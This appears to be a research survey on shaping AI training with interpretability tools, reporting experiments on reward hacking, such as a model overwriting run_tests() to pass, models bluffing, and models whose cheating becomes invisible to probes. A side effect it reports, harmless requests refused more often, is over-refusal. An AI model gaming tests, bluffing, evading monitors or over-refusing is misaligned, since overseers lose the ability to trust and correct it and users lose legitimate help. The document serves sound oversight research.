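# Using interpretability to shape AI training: the entry points and their costs

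## The training process and the places where internal readings can enter it

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network represents and computes internally. Researchers have mostly used it to examine models after training, but some now also use it during training, so that a reading of the network's internals changes what the network learns. They do this because some faults are hard to specify from a model's outputs alone. A checker given only the model's answer may be unable to distinguish an honest solution from a clever cheat, even where the network's internal state differs clearly between the two. The practice is contested because training against a reading can make the reading unreliable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that many people in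 AI safety seem to regard it as "the most forbidden technique", a view he disputes.

### One step of training

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

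During training, a formula called the loss scores those probabilities. In the simplest case, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, this is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

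Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of general text. Post-training then turns the resulting model into a usable assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, describes a typical order, with supervised fine-tuning first, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss from pretraining but trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. From these pairs, the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers well, according to the account of the earlier OLMo 2 recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

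Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss falls as the model widens the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected response, relative to the same gap in a frozen copy of the starting model. People don't have to do the marking. In most of the Olmo 3 preference data, a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response.

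In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating fixed text. A checker gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. These attempts are called on-policy data. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *WildTrace* (2026), which trained Olmo 3 through all three stages, used groups of 8. *Steering RL Training*, which compared ways to prevent reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task), used groups of 16.

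In that comparison, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to solve programming puzzles. The training environment checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), but the model's code could define its own run_tests() and so replace the real tests with ones that always pass. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one solves the puzzle, three overwrite the tests and twelve fail. Four attempts then get a reward of 1 and twelve get 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.25 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each of the four about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Each of the three cheating attempts therefore gets the same push as the one honest solution. Before training, the model had cheated or tried to in 0.09% of cases. In the real runs, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems.

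Nothing in the reward favours the honest solution over the cheat. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this underspecification: many different networks reach the same loss, and the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that reached it for the right reasons. Their proposal, and the general idea behind everything that follows, is to supply the missing preference from inside the network. (They work at Goodfire, a company whose stated aim is to steer training with interpretability, so they have a stake in the answer.)

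### Probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. To build one for reward hacking, a developer collects answers that overwrite the tests and answers that do not, runs the model over all of them, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The developer then uses a standard statistical method to find the weights v that best separate the two groups. For an activation vector z, the probe's score is ⟨z, v⟩ + b, the sum of each activation times its weight, plus a constant b. A high score means the answer looks like a hack. *Steering RL Training* used such a probe, fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning.

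The developer also has to decide where in an answer to take a reading. Fel and colleagues gave a model an arithmetic puzzle and told it not to open a file that contained the target number. They trained their probe to separate prohibited from permitted tool calls at the token that opens the call, then scored each attempt by the highest reading at any token. Averaging over tokens would have diluted the reading from a single forbidden action in a long transcript.

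The weights v also define a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space along which the concept varies. An even simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used this method for three concepts related to reward hacking, namely taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of an evaluation. For each, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept, and they avoided programming topics so that the direction would not just track coding vocabulary. They estimated each direction from 60 pairs and tested it on the other 20, where it made no errors. Twenty tidy sentence pairs are an easy test, though, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the direction will track cheating through hundreds of lines of code.

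A fitted probe and the difference of means can give different directions, and this matters more for training than for detection. A probe uses any activation that helps separate the classes, including ones that only cancel out noise, while the difference of means follows how the activations move when the concept changes. When Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a frozen image model to ignore the background in bird photographs, using the difference of means brought accuracy on the hardest group of images to about 90%, compared with about 80% for a fitted probe's direction.

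Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few of them at a time. Because of this restriction, many of the features each come to represent a single recognisable concept, and a person or another language model labels them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applied simple classifiers to SAE features to detect reward hacking. Across three model families, the detector's scores rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data.

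An SAE can also help to read the gradient. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* uses the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature, the researchers measured how far the gradient pointed along it, weighted by how active the feature was. The update strengthened maths and pirate speech, along with encouraging language and a habit of starting sentences with "So", and ordinary training has no way to apply only some of these changes.

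Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that all of these tools need a trained dictionary or labelled examples. They tested single neurons, which need neither. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

### Where a reading can enter

An entry point is a place in the training process where a reading of the model's internals can change what the model learns. There are eight, ordered roughly from most to least direct.

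1. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss, so that the gradient passes through the probe and pushes the weights towards activations that score lower.
2. In reinforcement learning they can subtract the score from an attempt's reward, which changes the attempts that training favours without sending a gradient through the probe.
3. They can screen the model's own attempts and drop those that the probe flags before computing the update.
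4. They can filter or reweight a fixed dataset before training, using internal readings to find the examples that would teach something unwanted.
5. They can edit the activations while the model trains, either by removing a concept direction or by adding one, in which case it is known as a steering vector.
6. They can control which part of the network stores new learning, for instance by confining the lessons of suspect examples to weights that they later delete.
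7. They can read probes on the same test prompts at every saved checkpoint, as *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) did to track precursors of reward hacking, and use the trend to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to keep.
8. They can choose an architecture that is easier to read, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which routes the model's predictions through annotated concepts.

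Researchers disagree about which stage of training would benefit most from interpretability. Goodfire expects the first benefits to come almost entirely in post-training, because by then the network has formed most of the concepts that interpretability tools can read. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for pretraining, on the grounds that constraints work best while the concepts are still forming. Each position suits the method involved, because a probe can only find concepts that already exist, while a readable architecture has to be in place before concepts are fully formed.

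### What it costs

Four kinds of cost recur at every entry point: compute and engineering, lost capability, off-target changes and monitoring cost.

The amount of compute needed varies greatly with the tool. A linear probe adds only a few thousand parameters to a model with billions. Goodfire used probes to reward a 12-billion-parameter model for avoiding hallucinations, and said each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as it would with a language model as judge. Training an SAE for a very large model takes much more compute. To train one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer, about 33 terabytes after compression, according to its paper *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The recording took around six hours on ten machines with eight processors each.

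People disagree about how much engineering this requires. In the February post, Nanda called using internals a "massive pain" in the highly optimised systems that train frontier models, and concluded that laboratories would bother only for major gains. Commenters objected that the reinforcement learning version looked easy, since it only involves running the model over the finished attempt, applying the probe and adding its output to the reward. One of them estimated that this would take "at most a few days" and did not think regularly refitting the probe would be very hard either. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be only "fairly annoying", since it means either reading activations during generation or processing every attempt a second time, but still expected resistance to any added complexity because a broken training run is so expensive. In a later comment, Nanda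 said that reward models, the networks developers have used to score answers in reinforcement learning, are basically probes on the last layer, and took this as a sign that the engineering is feasible.

Nobody in the exchange had measurements from a frontier training run, but the Kimi K2 work offers some indirect evidence. Goodfire had to modify the software that runs the model. That software splits and merges texts to keep the processors busy, which scrambles the record of which activation belongs to which token. After the fix, each machine could read 14,000 tokens a second. This makes the second pass over finished attempts look practical, though the model was not being trained at the time. It is weak evidence about passing gradients through a probe or using a probe that changes every hundred steps, where Nanda's case is stronger. How awkward these methods are to use matters beyond budgets,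 because it is the main reason Nanda is confident that frontier laboratories will not adopt them soon.

Lost capability means the model ends up worse at the task it was supposed to learn. Inaccurate detectors are one cause. In *Steering RL Training*, the model learned less about coding when it was penalized using a monitor that was right only 70% of the time, probably because some acceptable code was penalized too.

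Off-target changes are unintended shifts in behaviour. Fel and colleagues used an internal harmfulness score as a reward in training two chat models and nearly eliminated harmful answers. But the models also refused more of the harmless requests in a standard test, rising from about 2% for both before training to 14% for one and 20% for the other afterwards.

Using interpretability in training can make later tools worse at detecting unwanted behaviour, and this loss is called the monitoring cost. It arises because training lowers a probe's score in whatever way is easiest, which may be to change the activations while leaving the behaviour intact. Laboratories have growing reason to care about this loss. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers increasingly need internal readings to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment,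 because more of a model's reasoning does not appear in its written output.

How much training weakens monitoring depends on the detector. A frozen probe is fit once and not updated as the model trains; it can read either the changing model or a frozen copy of the original. A refitted probe is newly trained on the changed model's activations. A held-out detector has no influence on training. In the arithmetic experiment with the forbidden file, Fel and colleagues let gradients pass through the probe's score, and the original probe's accuracy on the trained model fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. A refitted probe reached at least 97%, which showed that the activations still contained the concept, though anyone relying on the original probe would have missed it.

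Ordinary training also changes how readable a model is. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined 61 models that researchers had trained to have known quirks. Among models that showed the same quirk equally strongly, how well interpretability tools worked depended on the training objective and the source of the data. Showing that an interpretability step reduced a detector's accuracy therefore requires a comparison with a second model that went through the same training without that step.

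## How training can favour hidden behaviour, and how to measure it

The best-known argument against training on internal readings is "The Most Forbidden Technique", a March 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes the post's central rule. Under this rule, developers may train an AI on its output, but they should never train it on the method that produced the output or on what an analysis technique finds about that method, because the technique "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving".

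The post drew on OpenAI's finding that a model trained to keep signs of cheating out of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) could keep cheating without showing those signs. Mowshowitz extended the lesson to interpretability in general. But avoiding training on the chain of thought doesn't fully protect it. Drori, lukemarks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can also make the written reasoning less revealing.

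### Why a penalty selects for a detector's errors

The earlier group of 16 attempts at a coding puzzle had one honest solution, three cheats that overwrote the tests and twelve failures. Suppose a probe catches two of the three cheats and the developer cuts their reward to 0. Only the honest solution and the missed cheat still have a reward of 1. The group's mean reward falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the push that GRPO gives to each of these two attempts rises from about +1.7 to about +2.6. The penalty stops training from reinforcing the two caught cheats, but it also makes training reinforce the missed one more strongly.

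How much this matters depends on why the probe missed that cheat. If the probe misses every kind of cheat a third of the time at random, cheating earns on average a third of the reward for honest solutions, and no kind of cheat gains on the others. If it always misses one particular kind, that kind earns as much as honest work, and training can make it more common. The pressure to hide therefore comes from systematic errors that the model can learn to exploit. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitors that are useful early in training may later miss the cheating that remains.

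Two research groups published mathematical treatments of this kind of selection in late 2026. Apollo Research wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want measurements that can settle arguments researchers have so far had mostly in words. Such measurements might settle the dispute over probes.

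Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address the same question with a formula short enough to write out. Let s be the trait score of an answer, for instance a probe's reading, and let T be the average score over all the answers the model might give. Let ω be the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

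where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the model's answers before the step, and Δs is the change in the score of one and the same answer. The derivation is brief. The new average is E[ω(s + Δs)], the old one is E[s], and because ω averages to 1, the difference between E[ωs] and E[s] is the covariance. Biologists know the result as the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next.

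The covariance term, called selection, captures changes in which answers the model gives. The other term, transmission, captures changes in how a fixed answer scores. If the trait is visible in the text, transmission is zero, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. If a probe that reads the model being trained measures the trait, transmission can be nonzero, because the network may come to represent the concept along another direction and the same text will then get a different score.

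In an invented example, half of a model's answers are cheats, which a probe scores at 1, and the other half are honest and score 0, so the average is 0.5. After some training, these cheats make up 40% of answers and the probe scores each of them at only 0.8, so the average falls by 0.18, to 0.32. Selection accounts for 0.10 of the fall, because there are fewer of these cheats. Transmission accounts for the other 0.08, because the probe scores the remaining cheats lower, and this part reflects no improvement in behaviour. The selection part may not reflect an improvement either, since the model may have replaced the missing cheats with others that score 0.

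Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions containing a hint from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied the share of correct hints from 10% to 90% across runs, and the formula closely tracked how much wrong hints came to sway the model. A reward can therefore change a trait that it doesn't directly score. For internal traits, they trained only the layers above the one they were reading, which fixed the transmission term at zero. Their experiments therefore support the selection term but don't test the transmission term, which matters most for a probe on a changing model.

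A hidden behaviour also has to occur before training can reinforce it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for how fast a behaviour grows under GRPO. In each batch, its log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, rises in proportion to π · Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour (its prevalence) and Ā is their average advantage over the rest of the group. The report found that π and Ā together predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than π alone, and it compared predicted with actual gains in 318 post-training runs. By this rule, a cheat that a probe always misses but that the model almost never tries will spread slowly at first. This slow phase may be short, since the model in *Steering RL Training* quickly went from almost never cheating to finding its loophole.

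### What the pressure depends on

It matters a great deal whether the signal reads the model being trained. Fel and colleagues show this by writing out the gradient of a penalty on a probe's score. In simplified form, with z for the score, ρ(z) for the penalty it incurs and π(τ) for the probability that the model writes attempt τ, the gradient is

E[ρ(z) · ∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(z) · ∇z].

The left-hand part makes high-scoring attempts less likely. The right-hand part lowers the score of an attempt the model has already written, and exists only if the developer lets gradients pass through the probe. These parts correspond closely to selection and transmission. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, each text's score stays the same throughout training, and the model can lower the penalty only by writing different text. If the probe reads the changing model but gradients don't pass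 through it, training doesn't directly optimise the score of a fixed text, but that score can still drift as the weights change.

In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda was less concerned about training on a probe's score when no gradients pass through it. One commenter expected the reverse, arguing that gradients through a particular probe would probably teach the model to fool only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might teach it to evade other probes too. Fel and colleagues' runs support Nanda's view so far, since the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

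Nanda worries more about a probe that the developer refits every 100 steps than about a frozen one. After training against a frozen probe, the developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Repeated refitting penalises each new form in which the concept becomes readable, so the concept may end up in a form that no probe can read. Another commenter argued that if the model has so far responded by moving the concept to a new direction that a linear probe can still find, it will probably do so again, so another refit is no riskier than the original decision to use a probe. Nanda replied that continued refitting puts far more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

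Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the bird, and penalised the model for relying on the direction that represented the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network moved the background information to another direction, where the penalty had no effect. As the commenter hoped, recomputing the direction every 50 steps made the method work better, raising accuracy on the hardest group of images from about 85% to 95%. But once the network could no longer avoid the penalty by moving the information, some forms of the penalty led it to stop encoding the background altogether, which left nothing about the background for a later probe to read.

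How fast the information moved depended on the learning rate and on how much the information could still improve performance on the task. Fel and colleagues showed that, in a simplified linear network, a new representation of the penalised concept grows in proportion to the correlation between the concept and the remaining error on the task. Once a model has finished learning the task, there is no remaining error to make the concept reappear. The pressure should therefore be greatest when the concept is useful for a task the model is still learning.

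Nanda also thinks the choice of target matters. Training a model to write code with fewer unnecessary error handlers is unlikely to make deception harder to detect, but training it against reward hacking might, because the representations involved may overlap with those an auditor wants to read.

### The easiest route

Everything so far explains how evasion can spread, but not why a model would learn it instead of behaving well. Nanda's main argument for optimism is that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If good behaviour would also work, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning that behaviour, which is a much weaker requirement. Goodfire calls this approach "not fighting backprop".

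On the coding puzzles, this means that a probe for cheating has a reasonable chance of working if the model can solve the puzzles honestly. If a puzzle has no solution, the model can earn reward only by cheating undetected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point more generally. Training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and the result also depends on how likely each pattern was to begin with. Honest solving and hidden cheating can both earn a high reward, so the outcome depends heavily on which is easier to reach from where the model starts.

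The argument is plausible, but it relies on a comparison that developers can rarely make in advance. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made such a comparison for a case where training did not involve a probe. They gave language models logic problems consisting of facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal followed. A model that said it did not follow had to list everything that did, so a checker could verify the answer. Verified answers received a reward of r. The researchers deliberately gave a different reward, b, for saying that the goal followed, even without a valid proof, and varied the ratio of r to b between runs. When the goal does not follow, claiming that it does is a bluff that always receives b, while the honest answer receives r only if the model gets the list right, which it does with probability p.

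Honesty earns a higher reward on average when pr is greater than b, so Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive when pr/b is above 1. They tested this in seven conditions, including logic problems, code and school mathematics, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. One 3-billion-parameter model had a p of 0.77 before training. All its runs with the checker at ratios of 0.80 and below collapsed into bluffing, while those at 0.95 and above all stayed honest or recovered.

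Some runs recovered at ratios below 1, which shows that the difficulty of the honest route can change during training. The checker rewarded only correct lists, so the model got better at producing them. At a ratio of 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which made honesty the better-rewarded option before the model stopped making honest attempts. Control runs instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate as the checker at the start. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed.

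The simple comparison of payoffs also leaves out how training on one kind of problem affects answers to another. When the goal does follow, training rightly teaches the model to say so, but this initially spills over and encourages bluffing on problems where the goal doesn't follow. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is p̃r/b > 1 + κ. Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the strength of the spillover, which fades as the model settles on the right answer to the problems that cause it. Spillover in the other direction limits how much a developer can gain by increasing the reward for honesty. In the code version, where the honest answer on a faulty program is to report a bug, two models trained at a ratio of 3 ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy.

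These results make Nanda's argument measurable and suggest that a developer should check how often a model succeeds honestly before relying on a penalty to stop it cheating. Penalising detected cheating lowers the average reward for cheating, but undetected cheating still gets the full reward. On tasks at the edge of a model's ability, honest success is rare, so the easiest-route argument is least reassuring.

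### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty based on a probe for cheating, and the probe stops raising alarms. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still be cheating in a form that a refitted probe can detect or in one that no available probe can. A fall in the penalty doesn't distinguish these outcomes, and neither does the failure of a particular detector, as Fel and colleagues point out. The table shows the result each test would typically give.

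| Outcome | Independent check of behaviour | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has gone | Finds little or no cheating | Raises few alarms | May still recognise examples of cheating |
| The behaviour remains and a refitted probe finds it | Finds cheating | Misses much of it | Detects it |
| The behaviour remains and no available probe finds it | Finds cheating | Misses much of it | Misses much of it |

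Only the check of behaviour can reliably separate a model that has stopped cheating from one whose cheating no probe can detect, and that check must not depend on the detector used in training. For the coding puzzles, a developer can run the real tests somewhere the model's code can't reach. Bottman and Oblomkov knew the right answer to every logic problem because they built each unsolvable one by altering a single rule in a solvable one. Such checks are much harder to construct for deception or hidden aims, which is one reason to want internal readings. Tests of the method therefore have to rely largely on artificial tasks with known answers, and it remains unproven that the results carry over to behaviour that is harder to check.

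The frozen probe shows whether the developer's existing tool still works. The refitted probe shows whether the model's activations still contain the information, but fitting it requires fresh labels for the behaviour. The two can disagree even when training has succeeded, as they did after Fel and colleagues suppressed the cheating in the experiment with the forbidden file. In that case, the frozen probe's failure makes monitoring harder but isn't evidence that the cheating survived.

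A claim that no probe can find a behaviour is only as strong as the probes researchers have tried. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of testing: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe that can pick up more complex patterns, a probe on a different layer, and a separate model that judges the input or output. The last level can reveal the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the trained model's activations are readable.

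One of their image experiments shows why the intermediate levels are worth the effort. They used LEACE to remove linearly readable information about the background from a middle layer during training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, which would suggest that the information was gone. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within the next two layers. The network had kept the background information in how the activations varied together, which a linear probe cannot detect. Language models rewarded for evading internal monitors have also shown mixed results, evading some kinds of monitor but not others.

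A held-out detector, unlike a refitted one, shows how well a tool works as an auditor would use it, without fresh labels from the trained model. To be informative, it should differ from the detector used in training by more than its random starting point. If one detector still works, that is weak evidence that others do. Nanda notes that nonlinear probes may keep working when linear ones fail, and that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, may keep working when probes fail.

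### How far ordinary training moves a probe

*Honesty Is a Race* shows how misleading all of these measurements could be without a control run, in which a model goes through the same training without a detector. In its experiments, the reward came from the checker or was given at random, and Bottman and Oblomkov used probes only to examine the models. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the activations to predict whether the goal in a problem followed from the rules. The probe was 99% accurate on the 3-billion-parameter model with a p of 0.77.

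They then applied this frozen probe to the trained models. In the ten runs from that model where honesty collapsed, the probe's accuracy fell to between 51% and 73%, although training had not penalised its score. Probes refitted to the same models were about 98% accurate. The drop is similar in size to the one Fel and colleagues measured after passing gradients through a probe. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a large fall in a frozen probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that training against the probe caused it.

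Most of the damage came from the probe's cutoff. The probe classified the goal as following whenever the score was above 0. In the collapsed models, problems where the goal did not follow had average scores between +2 and +13, so the probe misclassified most of them. Problems where it did follow scored higher, between +22 and +27. When one problem of each kind was picked at random, the one where the goal followed had the higher score 92% to 99% of the time. A developer with some labelled examples could therefore have repaired much of the probe by setting a new cutoff, without changing the probe's direction.

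With the old cutoff, the probe came to agree with the model's false answers. This is the failure that would matter most to an auditor, because a monitor that looked for a gap between the model's internal representations and its answers would have detected little wrong with the bluffs. The evidence comes from a small model, up to 160 training steps and a probe that read a single token position. Bottman and Oblomkov found a weaker version of the same pattern on a harder version of the task, where the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with.

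In the runs that ended honest, the frozen probe kept an accuracy of 91% or more with its original cutoff. Models with the same starting point and training algorithm could thus differ by 40 percentage points or more in the old probe's accuracy, depending on whether they had learned to bluff. This matters for choosing a control, because if a detector keeps a model honest while the control run learns to cheat, the detector may appear to have protected the probe when the difference really comes from the behaviour. The comparison is much cleaner if both models end up honest or both end up cheating. A developer who cannot arrange that should at least report both models' behaviour alongside the accuracy of the frozen and refitted probes, and should choose a new cutoff for the frozen probe in each model before judging how much harm the detector did.

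## Probe scores in the loss, with gradients passing through the probe

The most direct entry point is to add a probe's score to the loss, so that training lowers the score along with the error on the task:

total loss = task loss + λ × probe score.

The coefficient λ sets the score's weight in the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025) used this formula in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, with the next-token loss as the task loss. Their score was a frozen probe's estimated probability that a text was toxic.

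The probe converts its raw score, ⟨h, v⟩ + b for activations h, into a probability p. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to h is λ · p(1 − p) · v, so a training step pushes the activations along −v. Backpropagation carries the gradient to the earlier layers, whose weights change to produce this shift. Layers above the probe receive no gradient from the penalty but keep adapting to the task.

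Because of the factor p(1 − p), the push is strongest at p = 0.5 and nearly vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1, so it is weak even on text that the probe rates as almost certainly toxic. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different penalty, max(0, 1 + z), where z is the raw score before squashing. Its push is constant while z is above −1 and zero below that. With either penalty, v is the only information about the unwanted behaviour that reaches the weights.

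### When the probe and the behaviour point in different directions

Suppose a probe measures how far the activations lie along a unit direction w, while the behaviour depends on how far they lie along another unit direction, u, and the cosine between w and u is 0.3. The smallest change that lowers the probe's score by 4 is to move the activations by 4 against w, which lowers the behaviour's score by only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. To lower the behaviour's score by 4 by moving against w, the activations would have to move by more than 13.

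The task loss can undo even this small improvement. If the behaviour helps with the task, training also pushes the activations back along u, which is partly perpendicular to w. Moving about 1.26 in that perpendicular direction restores the lost 1.2 without changing the probe's score, so the behaviour returns to its original level while the score stays 4 lower.

The example is simplified. Training changes the weights, and each change moves the activations for many texts at once. If the activations all shift by the same amount, the probe still ranks the texts correctly and only needs a new cutoff. The model may also start to write different text as its activations change, which could be a real improvement. Behaviour in a real network rarely depends on a single direction, so nobody can simply look up the cosine.

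Wehner and Fritz's measurements give a rough idea of how large the mismatch might be. They fitted ten toxicity probes to ten different samples of 500 replies, and the average cosine between two probes was only 0.25. If the probes share one common direction and otherwise differ at random, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the shared direction. Under the same assumption, the average of all ten would have a cosine of about 0.88 with it, which is a good reason to try an ensemble. (The shared direction needn't be the one that drives the behaviour, of course.)

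### The toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic replies. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions and used a separate text classifier to judge the replies. Their probes took as input the activations at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of a reply.

Of the two training methods tested, only the supervised one passes gradients through the probe. It fine-tunes the model on 10,000 toxic comments, with a penalty in the loss based on the probe's score. A developer might use this method to train a model on useful information from an unfiltered scrape of social media without the model picking up its tone.

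In the preference-based method, the model writes five replies to each prompt. The reply with the lowest probe score is labeled chosen and the one with the highest is labeled rejected. Ordinary DPO then trains on these pairs, so the probe only supplies labels. As a baseline, Wehner and Fritz use the text classifier instead of the probe to pick the pairs.

They also tested three safeguards for monitoring: training against ten probes instead of one, holding two probes out of training, and fitting two new probes after training. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked toxic example scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

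| Training | Gradients through the probe | Toxic replies | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | No | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | Yes | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | Yes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | No | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
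| DPO, one probe | No | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | No | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty in the loss had little effect on toxicity. In a test of 100 replies, 35 were toxic with the penalty and 38 without it. That result comes from a single training run, and chance alone moves a rate like this by about 5 percentage points. A heavier penalty didn't clearly help either. When the researchers cycled through ten probes and raised λ from 1 to 1,000 in tenfold steps, the toxicity rates were 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%, compared with 40% without a penalty.

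One likely reason is that the supervised method trains on fixed text rather than the model's own replies, so the penalty can't directly favour politer ones. It can only change how the model represents toxic comments, while the task loss keeps teaching the model to predict them. The researchers had also fitted the probe to the model's replies, then applied it to comments by people, which are a different kind of text.

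The penalty also did little damage to monitoring. With one probe in the loss, that probe's AUC ended at 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a penalty. AUC fell by about 0.01 for the held-out probes and did not fall for the refitted ones. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless examples together, which leaves their order intact. AUC depends only on that order, so a monitor with a fixed cutoff could have missed many more toxic replies even though AUC fell only slightly.

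DPO reduced toxicity much more. After DPO, the probes worked better if a probe had picked the pairs than if the text classifier had. The researchers suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring replies makes the model more likely to keep the features that the probe reads, but the evidence for this is thin. The model trained with the text classifier also wrote the fewest toxic replies, which may have left fewer toxic examples for fitting and testing probes.

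Refitting was a sufficient safeguard in the supervised runs, where the ensemble brought no benefit. Averaging the ten probes did worse in the λ comparison than using them one at a time. In the DPO runs, using ten probes raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994 but did not lower toxicity. The held-out probes are a fairly weak check because they differ from the training probes only in the sample used to fit them.

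### Keeping the probe up to date

These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a probe in the loss has a large effect, because toxicity is easy to judge from text and the penalty was weak. Libon and colleagues got much larger effects by applying the penalty to text that the model had just written. They started with two models that readily answered harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had been disabled. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe scored every token, and the gradient passed through those scores into a small set of added weights. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

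With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The researchers then updated the probe after every change to the model, and harmful answers became much rarer. When Fel and colleagues reran this method, a standard 0-to-1 harmfulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 for Llama.

Updating the probe works better because it continues to track whatever currently separates harmful from harmless text. In the cosine example, w would keep moving, so a single shift of the activations would no longer keep the penalty low. Libon and colleagues updated the probe on a fixed set of labelled answers, but applied the penalty to the model's new answers. The model could therefore lower the penalty by writing harmless text, without losing the ability to recognise harmful text written by someone else.

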